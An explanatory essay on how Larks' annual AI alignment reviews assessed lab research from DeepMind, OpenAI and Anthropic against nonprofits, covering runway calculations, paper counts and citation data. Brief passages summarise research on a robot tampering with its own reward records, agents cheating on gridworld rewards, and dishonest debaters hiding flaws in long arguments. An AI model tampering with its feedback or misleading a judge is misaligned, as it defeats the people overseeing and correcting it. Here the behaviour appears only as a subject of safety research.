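# How Larks' annual AI alignment reviews treated research from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

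## What the reviews were and how they assessed an organisation

From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a yearly review of research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Larks worried mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Much of the research Larks reviewed therefore concerned AI alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems at least as capable as humans.

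The six editions appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Larks also posted later editions on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The two oldest editions cover 2016 and 2017, although the web addresses of their EA Forum pages carry the years 2017 and 2018.

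Larks wrote for people deciding where to give. By 2016 several charities were working on AI risk. Others had evaluated single organisations, but Larks knew of nobody who had compared them. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had recently examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI, and given it $500,000. Larks complained that its write-up did not address whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The reviews were meant to help donors with no inside contacts make that comparison. In 2021 Larks described the intended reader as someone who had ignored the field all year and wanted to choose about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers.

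The reviews covered about a dozen organisations at first and about thirty by the end. Most were nonprofits, meaning charities and university institutes that could in principle take donations. A few were labs, meaning companies or company-like organisations that developed advanced AI: OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and, at the end, Anthropic.

### An analyst for donors

In every introduction from 2016 on that describes the project, Larks likened the job to that of GiveWell, which compares global health charities and recommends the best to donors, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies so that investors can decide which shares to buy. The 2018 edition mentions that Larks had a new job at a hedge fund, and in 2021 Larks suggested that a background in institutional investment explained the weight the reviews put on historical results.

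Larks drew on the practices of investment analysis. Open Philanthropy had wanted to judge MIRI by the papers of its recent hires, reasoning that new donations would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, because a charity's productive new staff could hide a decline among its founders, just as a company can "buy growth" by adding new lines of business while its core business declines. Larks also asked charities to publish a short annual document with their goals, an assessment of how they had done against the previous year's goals, and a table of income and spending for three years. When senior staff visited cities with many donors, Larks wanted them to hold informal question sessions, much as company executives visit their investors.

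Larks admitted in the first edition that both comparisons have the same flaw. GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and an investor can look at profits, but nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, so the assessment had to rest on judgement. In both 2017 and 2018, Larks wrote of having once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science.

### From papers to runway

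Larks started each review with a year's papers, shifting the window back by a month because the review came out before the year had ended. The 2021 edition, for example, covers 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Larks sorted the papers by organisation, assigning joint work to the first author's employer, and wrote a paragraph on what each paper did, whether its argument held up and how much it added. In 2016 Larks described the questions behind these paragraphs, which included whether the paper gave new insight into the strategic situation or made progress on a problem that an advanced AI would face, and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Larks did not generally check proofs, and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

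Larks then compared this output with the organisation's budget to get what Larks called a sense of average cost-effectiveness, which is total output divided by total spending. Only the spending was expressed as a number. In 2017, for instance, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group studying several kinds of disaster, spent about $117,000, while MIRI spent about $1.9 million. Larks found GCRI's figure "shockingly low considering their productivity". This is a useful judgement about value for money, but a reader who rated GCRI's papers lower had no calculation to check.

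A good average does not settle where the next gift should go. A charity may have done excellent work and already hold enough money for years. In the first two editions Larks dealt with this by discussing factors that might raise or lower the value of further donations. By 2018 the introduction promised a comparison of each organisation's reserves with its next budget, as a measure of urgency. The usual name for this quantity is runway, the number of years an organisation could operate on what it has. Larks calculated it in 2021 as

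runway = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned spending

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied ways of breaking hard questions into easily checked pieces, is a simple example. It spent $1.2 million in 2020 and $1.4 million in 2021, and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022. It had around $3.8 million in cash and pledges. Dividing that by the planned 2022 spending gives 1.9 years of funding.

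Larks called such calculations "very naïve". A short runway could mean that an organisation was close to running out of money, or only that it planned to hire a lot of people. At its 2021 rate of spending, Ought's money would have lasted about 2.7 years, but its plan to grow made its need for funding look more urgent. The effect was larger for AI Impacts, a small group that researches when advanced AI might arrive. It had $340,000 and planned to spend $650,000, which gives a runway of about half a year. At its 2021 spending of $240,000, the money would have lasted about 1.4 years.

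The figure meant little for some university institutes. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told Larks that cash in hand was not a meaningful measure because the institute had to fund every employee for several years in advance. In 2018 Larks also subtracted already committed annual funding from the budget before dividing, but the 2021 formula left out this step.

In 2018 Larks gave less than full credence to charities that said they needed money because they wanted more than a year of runway. By 2021 the threshold had risen to "much more than 18 months or so". Larks reasoned that money held in reserve could be spent on research now, and that next year's donors could pay for next year's work. A charity with a year's reserves in December would also have the money it raised that month, giving it a margin before the next round of fundraising. Larks also feared that a charity with large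 reserves might "go rogue", since it would no longer need to convince donors of its value.

The 2018 edition adds a more speculative argument about donors and charities that disagree over reserves. If donors think a year of reserves is enough and a charity wants two, the charity cuts its activity to make its money last. Donors see the smaller budget, conclude that it needs smaller reserves, and give less, so the charity cuts again. Larks welcomed the eventual outcome, in which the overcautious charity's budget falls to zero and its funding goes to groups that turn donations into work more quickly.

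Larks also gave a reasonable argument for larger reserves: charities may be costly to create and to close, and a good one could be forced to close because donors temporarily lost interest. A company with a product to sell has less reason to worry about this. The 18-month limit was a rule of thumb, and Ought's runway of 1.9 years was only slightly over it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, exceeded it by much more. CHAI had around $11 million in 2021 and a runway that Larks put at 6.2 years, or close to five if it grew.

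### Published papers and past results

Larks mostly left out conferences, lobbying and popular writing, because papers are easier to measure and it is hard to know whom to credit when public interest in AI safety rises. Another reason was Larks' belief that success would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them better than political campaigning does.

The rule could change an organisation's standing considerably. In 2017 MIRI listed results on its own research forum among its main achievements. Larks thought they looked interesting but treated them as work in progress and waited for proper papers. Larks conceded that MIRI's research might be speeding up if the forum posts were counted, though counting papers suggested a "down year". MIRI became harder to assess in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its results private by default. Larks accepted that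 some safety research might be dangerous to publish, but saw no good way for an outsider to tell valuable secret work from idleness.

Judging by past output also disadvantages new organisations, since all their value lies in the future. Larks thought this was right for donors without close connections. In this view, people who know the founders should fund a new group, and the wider public can take over once the group has a record to inspect, roughly as a startup moves from private backers to the stock market. Larks was wary of the alternative of finding a brilliant person and funding them, because it risks rewarding skilled talkers and the donor's own friends.

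Larks had the same worry about private information, which tends to favour the people one is close to, whereas anyone can check public facts. An outsider who relies on public facts misses a good deal, including researchers' discussions in private documents, and Larks told readers who wanted the inside story to look elsewhere. Larks still emailed organisations with questions, mostly simple ones, and sometimes received answers that could not be published. In 2018 GCRI shared considerations that Larks could not disclose and that, by Larks' own account, may have affected the overall conclusion.

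Larks wanted readers to make up their own minds, so the reviews gave the personal donation decision in rot13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Readers can quickly decode it by applying the same step again, but they won't see the decision by accident before weighing the evidence. Larks used rot13 in the first edition and was still using it in 2021, when the introduction to the coded passage "strongly" recommended reaching a conclusion before decoding it.

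### Nonprofit entries and lab entries

OpenAI had an entry in the 2016 review, but it was only a few sentences long. Larks promised a longer one if the review proved useful enough to repeat. In 2017 no lab had its own entry, and Larks discussed lab papers among work by "other parties". In 2018 DeepMind received its first entry, and OpenAI received a full one with comments on each paper. Anthropic first appeared in 2021, the year it was founded.

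By then a lab's entry looked much like a nonprofit's at the top, with a description of the organisation followed by comments on its research. The difference lay in the finances:

| 2021 entry | Ought | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers summarised in the entry | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spending in 2021 | $1.4m | not given | not given | not given |
| Planned spending in 2022 | $2.0m | not given | not given | not given |
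| Cash and pledges | $3.8m | not given | not given | not given |
| Runway | 1.9 years | not given | not given | not given |
| Other financial information | 2020 spending; where to donate | early money from Elon Musk; a $1bn Microsoft investment | part of Google | well-funded for-profit startup |

Anthropic's figure is zero because its first publication missed the cut-off by one day. The gaps in the financial rows are more systematic. The 2020 entries for OpenAI and DeepMind also lack an annual budget, reserves and a runway. Without a budget, Larks could not compare a lab's output with its spending, and could only read and judge its papers. Some nonprofits left gaps too. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford University's research centre on existential risk, shared no financial figures because the university had barred it from fundraising in 2021. Larks treated the missing figures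 as an obstacle to proper scrutiny.

Larks also sent nonprofits drafts of their sections before publication, and the 2021 edition lists 22 organisations whose representatives received one. No lab is on that list, nor on the lists in the 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020 editions. This isn't proof that no lab received a draft, because Larks added in 2021 that the list might omit others by mistake, but it suggests that nonprofits had a chance to correct errors and supply context that the labs did not. Some nonprofits also influenced whether they were assessed. FHI asked to stay out of the 2017 assessment, and Larks gave it only a brief mention. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, asked Larks to remove its section after the 2018 edition had come out, and Larks "reluctantly" did so.

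Larks' personal ties were also mainly to the nonprofits. In the early editions, Larks disclosed a past internship at MIRI, an undated and possibly unsuccessful job application to FHI, and friends at many of the reviewed organisations.

In 2018 Larks listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the organisations where friends worked. Larks said there were no financial ties beyond donations, and advised readers worried about bias to give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends.

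Larks held others to a high standard on disclosure, and in 2016 had called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read". But the 2021 edition opens by admitting that Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest during the year and could not disclose all of them individually, because of another ethical constraint. Larks wrote that readers should assume there could be a conflict with "any and all reviewed organisations", which includes the three labs. The coded passage at the end repeats the warning and adds that the donation it describes is not a recommendation. Sceptical readers could no longer adjust for friendships Larks had named, as they could in 2018, so their best remaining check was to compare the papers with what Larks had written about them.

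## How the reviews summarised and criticised lab papers

Larks usually began a paragraph on a paper with the first author's name and the title, then explained the main idea informally and raised any doubts. Some paragraphs ended with a verdict, the most positive being "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper." Many had no verdict, so readers had to infer Larks' opinion from the tone and the objections.

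In 2020 and 2021 Larks also tagged each paper by topic, such as #Interpretability or #Capabilities, so that readers could search a very long document for one subject. The tags, which Larks called "un-scientifically-chosen", don't rate a paper's quality.

### Curve Circuits and the missing Anthropic paper

A good example is Larks' 2021 paragraph on *Curve Circuits*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts automatically. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but it is usually hard to say what they do. The researchers studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. This part has more than 50,000 parameters. They worked out what its individual neurons, or small computing units, responded to, and described in English how the neurons worked together. They then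 used the description to build a replacement by hand that did more or less the same job.

Larks called the paper excellent and admitted being surprised that a neural network could be so explainable. The rebuilding step is the strongest part of the evidence, because a wrong explanation of a neuron would be unlikely to produce a working replacement. Looking at a few pictures is a weaker test, since it is easy to come up with a plausible explanation that fits them.

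Larks was unsure how far the result would generalise. Researchers can see what a neuron in a vision network means by looking at the pictures that activate it, but Larks wondered whether this would be as easy in a language model.

A researcher replied under the LessWrong copy of the review that their team had released its first paper extending the circuits work from vision to language models the day before. The team couldn't quite interpret individual neurons, but could sometimes interpret an attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another. The reply did not give the paper's title, but the date and subject match Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Curve Circuits*, had by then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

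That paper came out too late for the 2021 review. Anthropic's first publication, a different paper from earlier in the same month, also missed it, by one day. Larks held that first publication over for the following year's edition, but the series ended in 2021, so Larks never reviewed a paper led by Anthropic. The company's entry describes Anthropic as "highly safety aligned" but includes no research from which a reader could judge that description.

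Larks' doubt proved reasonable. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that many neurons in a small language model responded to several unrelated things. They used dictionary learning to split the network's activity into features, which people found easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2026 researchers were still debating how much individual neurons can explain.

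### Training AI on human judgement

Much of the lab research that Larks praised addressed one practical problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, people instead compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the reward.

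Larks wrote that this was possibly the best paper of 2017 and that the method worked much better than expected. Larks had earlier found Christiano's ideas about training AI in stages interesting but remote from mainstream machine learning. By the end of 2017, after seeing more practical papers on learning by imitation, Larks considered these ideas a promising way to bring safety into the mainstream.

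In 2020 Larks reviewed *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text. They paid contractors by the hour to compare summaries, which gave them better judgements than the usual cheap online labour. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. For Reddit posts and Daily Mail articles, the model's summaries were on average better than those written by people, though Larks cautioned that the human ones "were hardly Shakespeare".

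Larks was also interested in what happens when the reward model is slightly wrong. A system trained to score highly will exploit any gap between the score and what people want. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise the score before the summaries got worse. Larks also liked their observation that the model had learned the human raters' preference for longer summaries.

A more capable system might also interfere with the feedback itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a DeepMind paper by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues that Larks reviewed in 2020, addresses this problem. Suppose a cleaning robot can alter its records so that every rating reads 100. In ordinary training, it receives 100 for altering the records and learns to do it again. Under the DeepMind method, the robot asks for a rating of a separately chosen action instead of the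 one it has just taken. The false 100 then goes to whichever action the robot asked about, so tampering gains no special advantage.

Larks thought the method was a cool idea and an improvement, but it relies on assumptions about how tampering distorts the feedback that Larks did not find obvious. Larks also pointed out that the method does not reward tampering, but does not strongly discourage it either. A robot that tampered by accident, or for some other reason, would therefore have little incentive to stop.

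### The debate papers

Larks followed another OpenAI idea across three editions. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two advanced AI systems argue before a human judge who knows much less than they do. Larks compared this to a trial in which two expert legal teams address an ordinary jury. If exposing a lie is easier than maintaining one, honesty should be the winning strategy, and a weak judge could safely supervise strong systems. Larks called the paper excellent.

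Larks reviewed a progress report by Beth Barnes and Christiano on the versions of debate that OpenAI had tried by 2020. Debaters could exploit ambiguous wording or gain an advantage by controlling how the question was framed. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to address this, for example by adding cross-examination, which forces a debater to stay consistent. Larks particularly liked that they described what went wrong and how they corrected it, instead of presenting only the final design. But Larks wasn't sure that cross-examination was the right fix, and would have preferred rules that worked within each small part of an argument.

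The next update, in the 2021 edition, was less encouraging. Barnes and Christiano described a problem they had not been able to solve, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge never gets decisive evidence. Larks wrote that such arguments had always been theoretically possible, and that the new finding was how commonly they can arise.

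This weakens the 2018 proposal's assumption that lies are easier to expose than to maintain. Larks explained the new problem clearly but did not revisit the earlier verdict. The 2018 "excellent" makes sense as praise for a clever, well-presented idea, since nobody yet knew how well it would work with real people and hard questions.

### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Larks thought safety research was worth less if it also made AI more powerful. Larks reasoned that the world needs to solve several problems before it can build general AI safely, and that faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to solve them. But Larks thought capabilities research could be more valuable if it led other researchers towards kinds of AI that are easier to make safe.

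OpenAI's 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* described a forerunner of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Mark Chen and colleagues further trained a large language model on public code, had it write short Python functions from English descriptions, and ran automatic tests to check whether each function worked.

Larks saw a potentially good safety lesson in the work. The model could write both good and bad code, and if a user's own code was bad, it continued in the same style. The users who most needed help could therefore get worse help than the model was able to give. Larks still concluded that the work looked more like capabilities research and tagged it accordingly. That seems right, since the main product was a better programming model.

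DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by Adam Stooke and colleagues, received the same tag. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero could learn chess, shogi or Go with one algorithm, but learning one game did not help it with the others. Stooke and colleagues built XLand, a 3D world that they could rearrange into many different tasks. They kept giving their agents tasks that were hard but not impossible, hoping the agents would pick up general lessons. Larks called the paper "worryingly-titled" and explained why the method might produce broader skills, but noted that the skills were general only relative to XLand.

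Larks did not apply this test evenly. The 2020 OpenAI entry included *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. Larks wrote that at sufficient size such a model gains "something like general purpose intelligence", and praised the paper's discussion of misuse. Larks did not complain that the work might speed up dangerous AI, although that complaint applied at least as well to GPT-3 as to the code model.

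### Work that others might have done anyway

In 2021 Larks wrote that research on making current systems safer gives quick feedback, but that people with no interest in advanced AI are more likely to do it anyway. Research on superintelligent AI is less likely to happen otherwise, but it depends more on arguments that nobody can yet test.

This should affect how one values lab research, much of which deals with current systems. Yet Larks never said in the 2020 and 2021 lab entries that a particular paper would have been written regardless. A likely example of such work is a DeepMind article on safety measures for AI that controls cooling in Google's data centres, which Larks described in one sentence in 2018 without giving a verdict. Google had an obvious commercial reason to keep its data centres from overheating, so it would probably have done this work without any concern about human extinction.

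*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, provides a set of simple grid-based tests for AI agents. In some of them, an agent can score well while causing unwanted side effects or cheating on its reward, and researchers can check whether it does. Larks called the paper excellent in 2018 and hoped that it would one day seem odd for a machine learning paper not to report results on these tests.

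Larks then checked whether other researchers had used the gridworlds in the following year. This was useful because much of the paper's value depended on other people adopting the tests. Only one paper that cited the gridworlds had used them, although a blog post by the researcher Alex Turner had too. Larks reported being only slightly less enthusiastic as a result. Larks also warned that an algorithm could pass the tests unfairly if its designer gave it information it shouldn't have.

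### Work on present-day harms

Larks was generally sceptical of efforts to connect catastrophic risk with the everyday problems of AI. A driverless car crash is a local tragedy, and Larks thought companies already had good reasons to prevent it. Larks saw concerns about algorithmic bias as mostly political, though somewhat related to the problem of teaching AI human values.

This view influenced the 2021 paragraph on *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, in which Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested ways to stop language models from producing toxic text. Larks reported that automatic filters often flagged harmless text and could make the model's answers worse in other respects. Larks' main criticism was that the paper's ethics section listed several issues but did not mention that the approach must, by design, suppress whole classes of "true and important statements".

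It is reasonable to ask whether a filter removes things people ought to be able to say, but Larks gave no example of a true statement that the method would suppress, so readers can't tell how serious the omission was. Welbl and colleagues had also reported that the methods made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Larks did not mention this related problem, and discussing it would have made the criticism more useful.

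Larks' own philosophical views influenced the reviews of work by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Larks found Gabriel's 2020 paper on values and alignment "quite sophisticated" and liked its point that technical choices can rule out some ethical theories. For example, an AI that only maximises a number could not satisfy a theory that requires it to act for the right reasons. In 2021 Gabriel applied John Rawls' theory of justice to AI. Larks was unconvinced because Rawls' principles seemed arbitrary and too averse to risk, an objection that readers who accept Rawls have little reason to share.

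### Comments on the labs themselves

Larks also commented on how the labs behaved. In December 2020 most of OpenAI's safety team left. Most of those who left, including Amodei and Olah, founded Anthropic, while Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The departures were officially unrelated to each other and to any problems at OpenAI. Larks wrote in 2021 that the reasons given did not fully make sense, and asked why the researchers couldn't have done the same safety work at OpenAI. Larks added that OpenAI did not seem to have replacements ready, though by then it had Leike, who had left DeepMind in 2020.

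This was a sensible question for an outsider to ask, especially because OpenAI had lost people whose papers Larks had rated highly. But Larks had no evidence about the real reasons and did not suggest any.

Larks called one clause of OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, "very sensible". In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and came close to building general AI first. But three years later Larks reviewed a paper on competition law by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, and agreed with them that keeping the promise could break European Union rules against collusion. The risk would be greatest late in a race between market leaders, which is when the promise would matter most.

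### How far readers could rely on the judgements

Larks took most proofs and simulation results on trust. The finding that OpenAI's summaries beat human ones, for example, was OpenAI's own, as Larks understood it. Larks' contribution was to judge whether a paper's question was important and whether its conclusion followed.

Larks also admitted to not being an expert and to finding technical papers harder to assess than essays, even though the technical papers were usually more valuable. In 2018, for example, Larks called Christiano's *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* excellent but was unsure why its authors had made one of their main design choices. By 2021, Larks also reported spending more time collecting information and less analysing it.

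Readers caught some mistakes after publication. The 2021 edition covers *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions, by researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. Larks first gave the OpenAI contributor's employer as Open Philanthropy, and a commenter on LessWrong corrected it. The commenter, evidently a co-author, also explained that all the paper's results relied on people to judge whether the answers were true. Larks had mentioned only the use of GPT-3 as a judge, which the researchers had tested as a substitute for people. These errors were small, but a lab researcher who saw a draft could have caught them earlier.

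Larks mostly avoided naming bad work. In 2017 Larks wrote that many papers improved safety in a narrow sense while probably speeding up the arrival of unsafe AI, but declined "for obvious reasons" to identify them. In later editions Larks wrote that people in the field tended to ignore weak research. Larks recognised the drawbacks of this habit, having sometimes seen respected colleagues admire work that Larks thought was pointless, and having learned only by chance that others had a low opinion of papers Larks respected. Larks still mostly followed it, partly out of a dislike of conflict. Readers therefore can't tell whether a lab paper is missing from the reviews because Larks had no time for it, thought it irrelevant, or considered it harmful.

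## How lab output compared with that of nonprofits

Larks gave each organisation its own entry and never ranked the labs against the nonprofits. Readers could make their own rough comparison from the number of papers Larks discussed, the verdicts on them, and some citation figures in the 2020 edition.

### Counting papers

The simplest measure is the number of publications that received their own paragraph in an organisation's entry:

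| Entry | 2020 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 3 |
| DeepMind | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | not yet founded | 0 |
| CHAI | 10 | 12 |
| FHI | 23 | 7 |
| MIRI | 3 | 4 |

By this count the labs look small. In 2021 the three of them together had half as many papers as CHAI.

However, the totals are a poor guide to how much research each group did. Larks warned that CHAI's academics produced far more than the review could cover, so its entry included only what seemed most interesting. For a small group that wrote one report, the review would have covered everything. FHI's total fell sharply in 2021 partly because its governance team left to become a separate organisation, GovAI, which had eight paragraphs of its own that year.

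The items also differ greatly in size. FHI's total for 2020 includes both *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a short guide to writing the impact statements that a machine learning conference had begun to require. CHAI's includes a new edition of a standard AI textbook. MIRI's four items in 2021 were a mathematical paper, a discussion transcript, a written debate and a prize announcement.

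Some of the lab papers were not really safety research by Larks' own labels. Larks tagged only three papers #Capabilities in 2021, and labs led two of them. Without those two, the labs' total for the year falls from six to four.

MIRI, by contrast, had a low count because it kept most of its research private. Larks' reliance on published work could have been unfair to MIRI, but it proved fairly sound. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding it down. Larks had given MIRI little credit for this secret work, so the news did not much change Larks' opinion.

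### Joint papers

Larks listed joint papers under the first author's organisation, which avoided reviewing them twice but made the labs' contribution look smaller. In the 2020 edition, six papers listed under FHI or CHAI had co-authors from DeepMind, and a seventh had one from OpenAI. Larks noted nonprofit co-authors on only one lab-led paper that year, an OpenAI report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims.

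If each paper counted once for every organisation that Larks named, DeepMind's 2020 total would rise from four to ten and OpenAI's from six to eight. In 2021, OpenAI's would rise from three to seven and DeepMind's from three to six. Anthropic would have one paper instead of none, because one of its researchers and one at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-wrote a paper on how governments should monitor AI. The nonprofits would gain too. CHAI's 2020 total would rise from ten to twelve, but its lead over DeepMind would shrink from six papers to two.

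Counting papers by the first author's employer can also obscure whose ideas they contain. One item in FHI's 2020 entry explains Paul Christiano's plan for training AI in stages. Chi Nguyen wrote it while at FHI, so it counts only toward FHI's total, although Christiano was then at OpenAI and added comments.

Researchers also changed employers. Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter that summarised new alignment papers, finished a doctorate at CHAI in 2020 and moved to DeepMind. Larks thought this was unfortunate for CHAI but probably good for the world. The 2021 edition still lists under CHAI a paper led by Shah, about a competition to train AI from human feedback in Minecraft. That is reasonable if Shah did the work at CHAI, but it makes the count a poor guide for donors and job applicants to where Shah worked that December.

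### The papers Larks called excellent

A count treats a brilliant paper and a dull one alike, so Larks' verdicts may be more informative. Larks called five papers "excellent" in 2021:

| First author | Listed under | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | OpenAI | how a vision network detects curves |
| Cohen | FHI | learning safely by imitation |
| Garrabrant | MIRI | a new mathematical approach to cause and effect |
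| Hua | CSER | competition law and cooperation between AI developers |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | getting large models to use abilities they already have |

Only one of the five was led by a lab, but the FHI paper had a DeepMind co-author. In that paper, Michael Cohen and colleagues describe a system that learns by copying a teacher and queries the teacher when it is uncertain. The system keeps several plausible models of what the teacher would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives a 90% chance that the teacher turns left and 10% right, while another gives 30% and 70%, the system turns left with probability 0.3, turns right with probability 0.1, and queries the teacher with the remaining probability of 0.6. As the system rules out wrong models, the remaining ones agree more and it queries the teacher less often. The safety guarantee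 requires the correct model to be among the plausible ones at the start, and Larks wasn't sure that it would be.

Hua's paper was about the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival, and Ajeya Cotra's used OpenAI's GPT-3 as its main example of a model with unused abilities. Of the five papers, only Garrabrant's has no obvious connection to a lab.

In the 2021 edition, Larks called one of the six lab-led papers "excellent", compared with one of seven from FHI, one of five from CSER, one of four from MIRI and none of twelve from CHAI. These numbers are too small to show that one group did better work than another, and Larks did not grade papers on a fixed scale. In the 2020 edition Larks called only one publication excellent, an overview of recent alignment research that Shah wrote at CHAI, but in 2018 Larks had used the word for at least three lab papers. Larks wrote in 2021 that more and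 more of the best work was being done inside companies, but a reader would not conclude this from that year's verdicts alone.

### What the citation figures add

In the 2020 edition Larks also reported how often other researchers had cited each organisation's work. The figures came from Riedel and Deibel, who had built a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. They divided the research into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and meta safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Larks gave these places for 2016 to 2020:

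| Organisation | Technical safety | Meta safety |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | second | not given |
| MIRI | third | not given |
| OpenAI | third | not given |
| FHI | "respectable" | first |
| GCRI | not given | second |
| CSER | not given | third |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | not given | third |
| DeepMind | not given | not given |

No organization is named as first in technical safety. DeepMind is the most likely candidate, because Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical research, and Larks puts CHAI, FHI and OpenAI below first place. But this is an inference, since Riedel and Deibel were describing the number of papers and Larks was reporting citations.

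Larks places both MIRI and OpenAI third, and CSER and the Leverhulme Centre also share a place. Exact ties are unlikely when credit for joint papers is divided into fractions, so the places are probably approximate, and the order of MIRI and OpenAI is uncertain.

Riedel and Deibel tried to include every formal publication since 2016 from 17 organisations, two of which were labs, DeepMind and OpenAI. This gave them about 360 items. To qualify, a paper had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI and contribute to it, and they excluded papers that would probably have been written without that concern. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding. They took citation counts from Google Scholar and divided each paper's citations equally among the organisations linked to it.

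If citations are split equally, a paper from FHI and DeepMind with 40 citations would give each of them 20. Under Larks' rule, if the paper's first author worked at FHI, it would appear only under FHI. The equal split is fairer to labs whose researchers often join projects led by others, but it can be too generous, since an organisation that contributed one author out of ten receives as much credit as the one that led the work.

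The figures leave out blog posts, which hurts organisations that publish informally. This clearly affects MIRI, but it also excludes OpenAI's updates on AI debate, which appeared on a forum. The figures also favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. Riedel and Deibel themselves called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive", and compared a paper's citations to the popularity of a topic on Twitter.

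The choice of papers is the most serious problem for a comparison involving DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, pointed out in a comment that the database included a good deal of DeepMind's work on making AI systems robust to misleading inputs but left out similar work by academics. It included a Dan Hendrycks paper with DeepMind co-authors, but not another Hendrycks paper that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. Steinhardt argued that if two academic papers under discussion did not belong, about half of DeepMind's papers did not belong either. Riedel replied that most of those DeepMind papers should be removed.

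Robustness is also useful in ordinary products, so papers on it attract readers who have no interest in transformative AI. DeepMind could have ranked first under the original selection of papers but lower under a stricter one. MIRI's mathematical work has fewer readers of that kind, and Larks valued it partly because nobody else was likely to do it, which a citation count doesn't measure.

Larks compared organisations every year, hoping that their output was stable enough for this to be reasonable. The database also suggests that it may not have been, at least in 2020. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, with falls at CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel suspected the pandemic, missing papers or a move to blog posts, but could not explain the fall and decided not to compare organisations year by year.

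These figures weren't completely independent of the reviews. Larks gave Riedel and Deibel feedback on their study, and thanked Riedel for detailed comments on the 2020 edition.

### Why the labs' value for money could not be compared

For most nonprofits, a reader could at least try to compare output with spending. CHAI spent $1.25 million in 2021, or about $104,000 for each paper Larks reviewed. MIRI spent around $7.5 million, or about $1.9 million for each item. Larks did not publish these ratios, which would have been very unfair to MIRI because the count of items leaves out its private research. But a reader could start from them and adjust.

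Larks could not make this calculation for the labs, because their entries gave no budgets. Even a published total would not have been enough. Most of a lab's money goes into building more capable AI, so dividing its whole budget by a few safety papers would make the safety research look far more expensive than it was. Counting only the safety team's salaries would give too low a figure, because the team also uses computers and models that the company has paid for. OpenAI's research on summaries, for example, depended on large language models that a small charity could not have afforded to train. A fair estimate would include part of that cost, but Larks had no information for working out how much.

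The missing budgets matter much more to a donor than to someone who only wants to know which research is good. A donor could read an impressive paper from DeepMind and still not know how much it cost to produce.

### Sorting research by subject

Many readers needed to find out what researchers had learned about a problem more than they needed to compare organisations. Larks' topic tags helped them a little, and in the 2020 and 2021 editions Larks recommended an overview by Steinhardt arranged by topic. A note drafted for Shah's newsletter recommended Riedel and Deibel's database to anyone who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in the field, but did not cover the analysis because the newsletter focused on the research itself.

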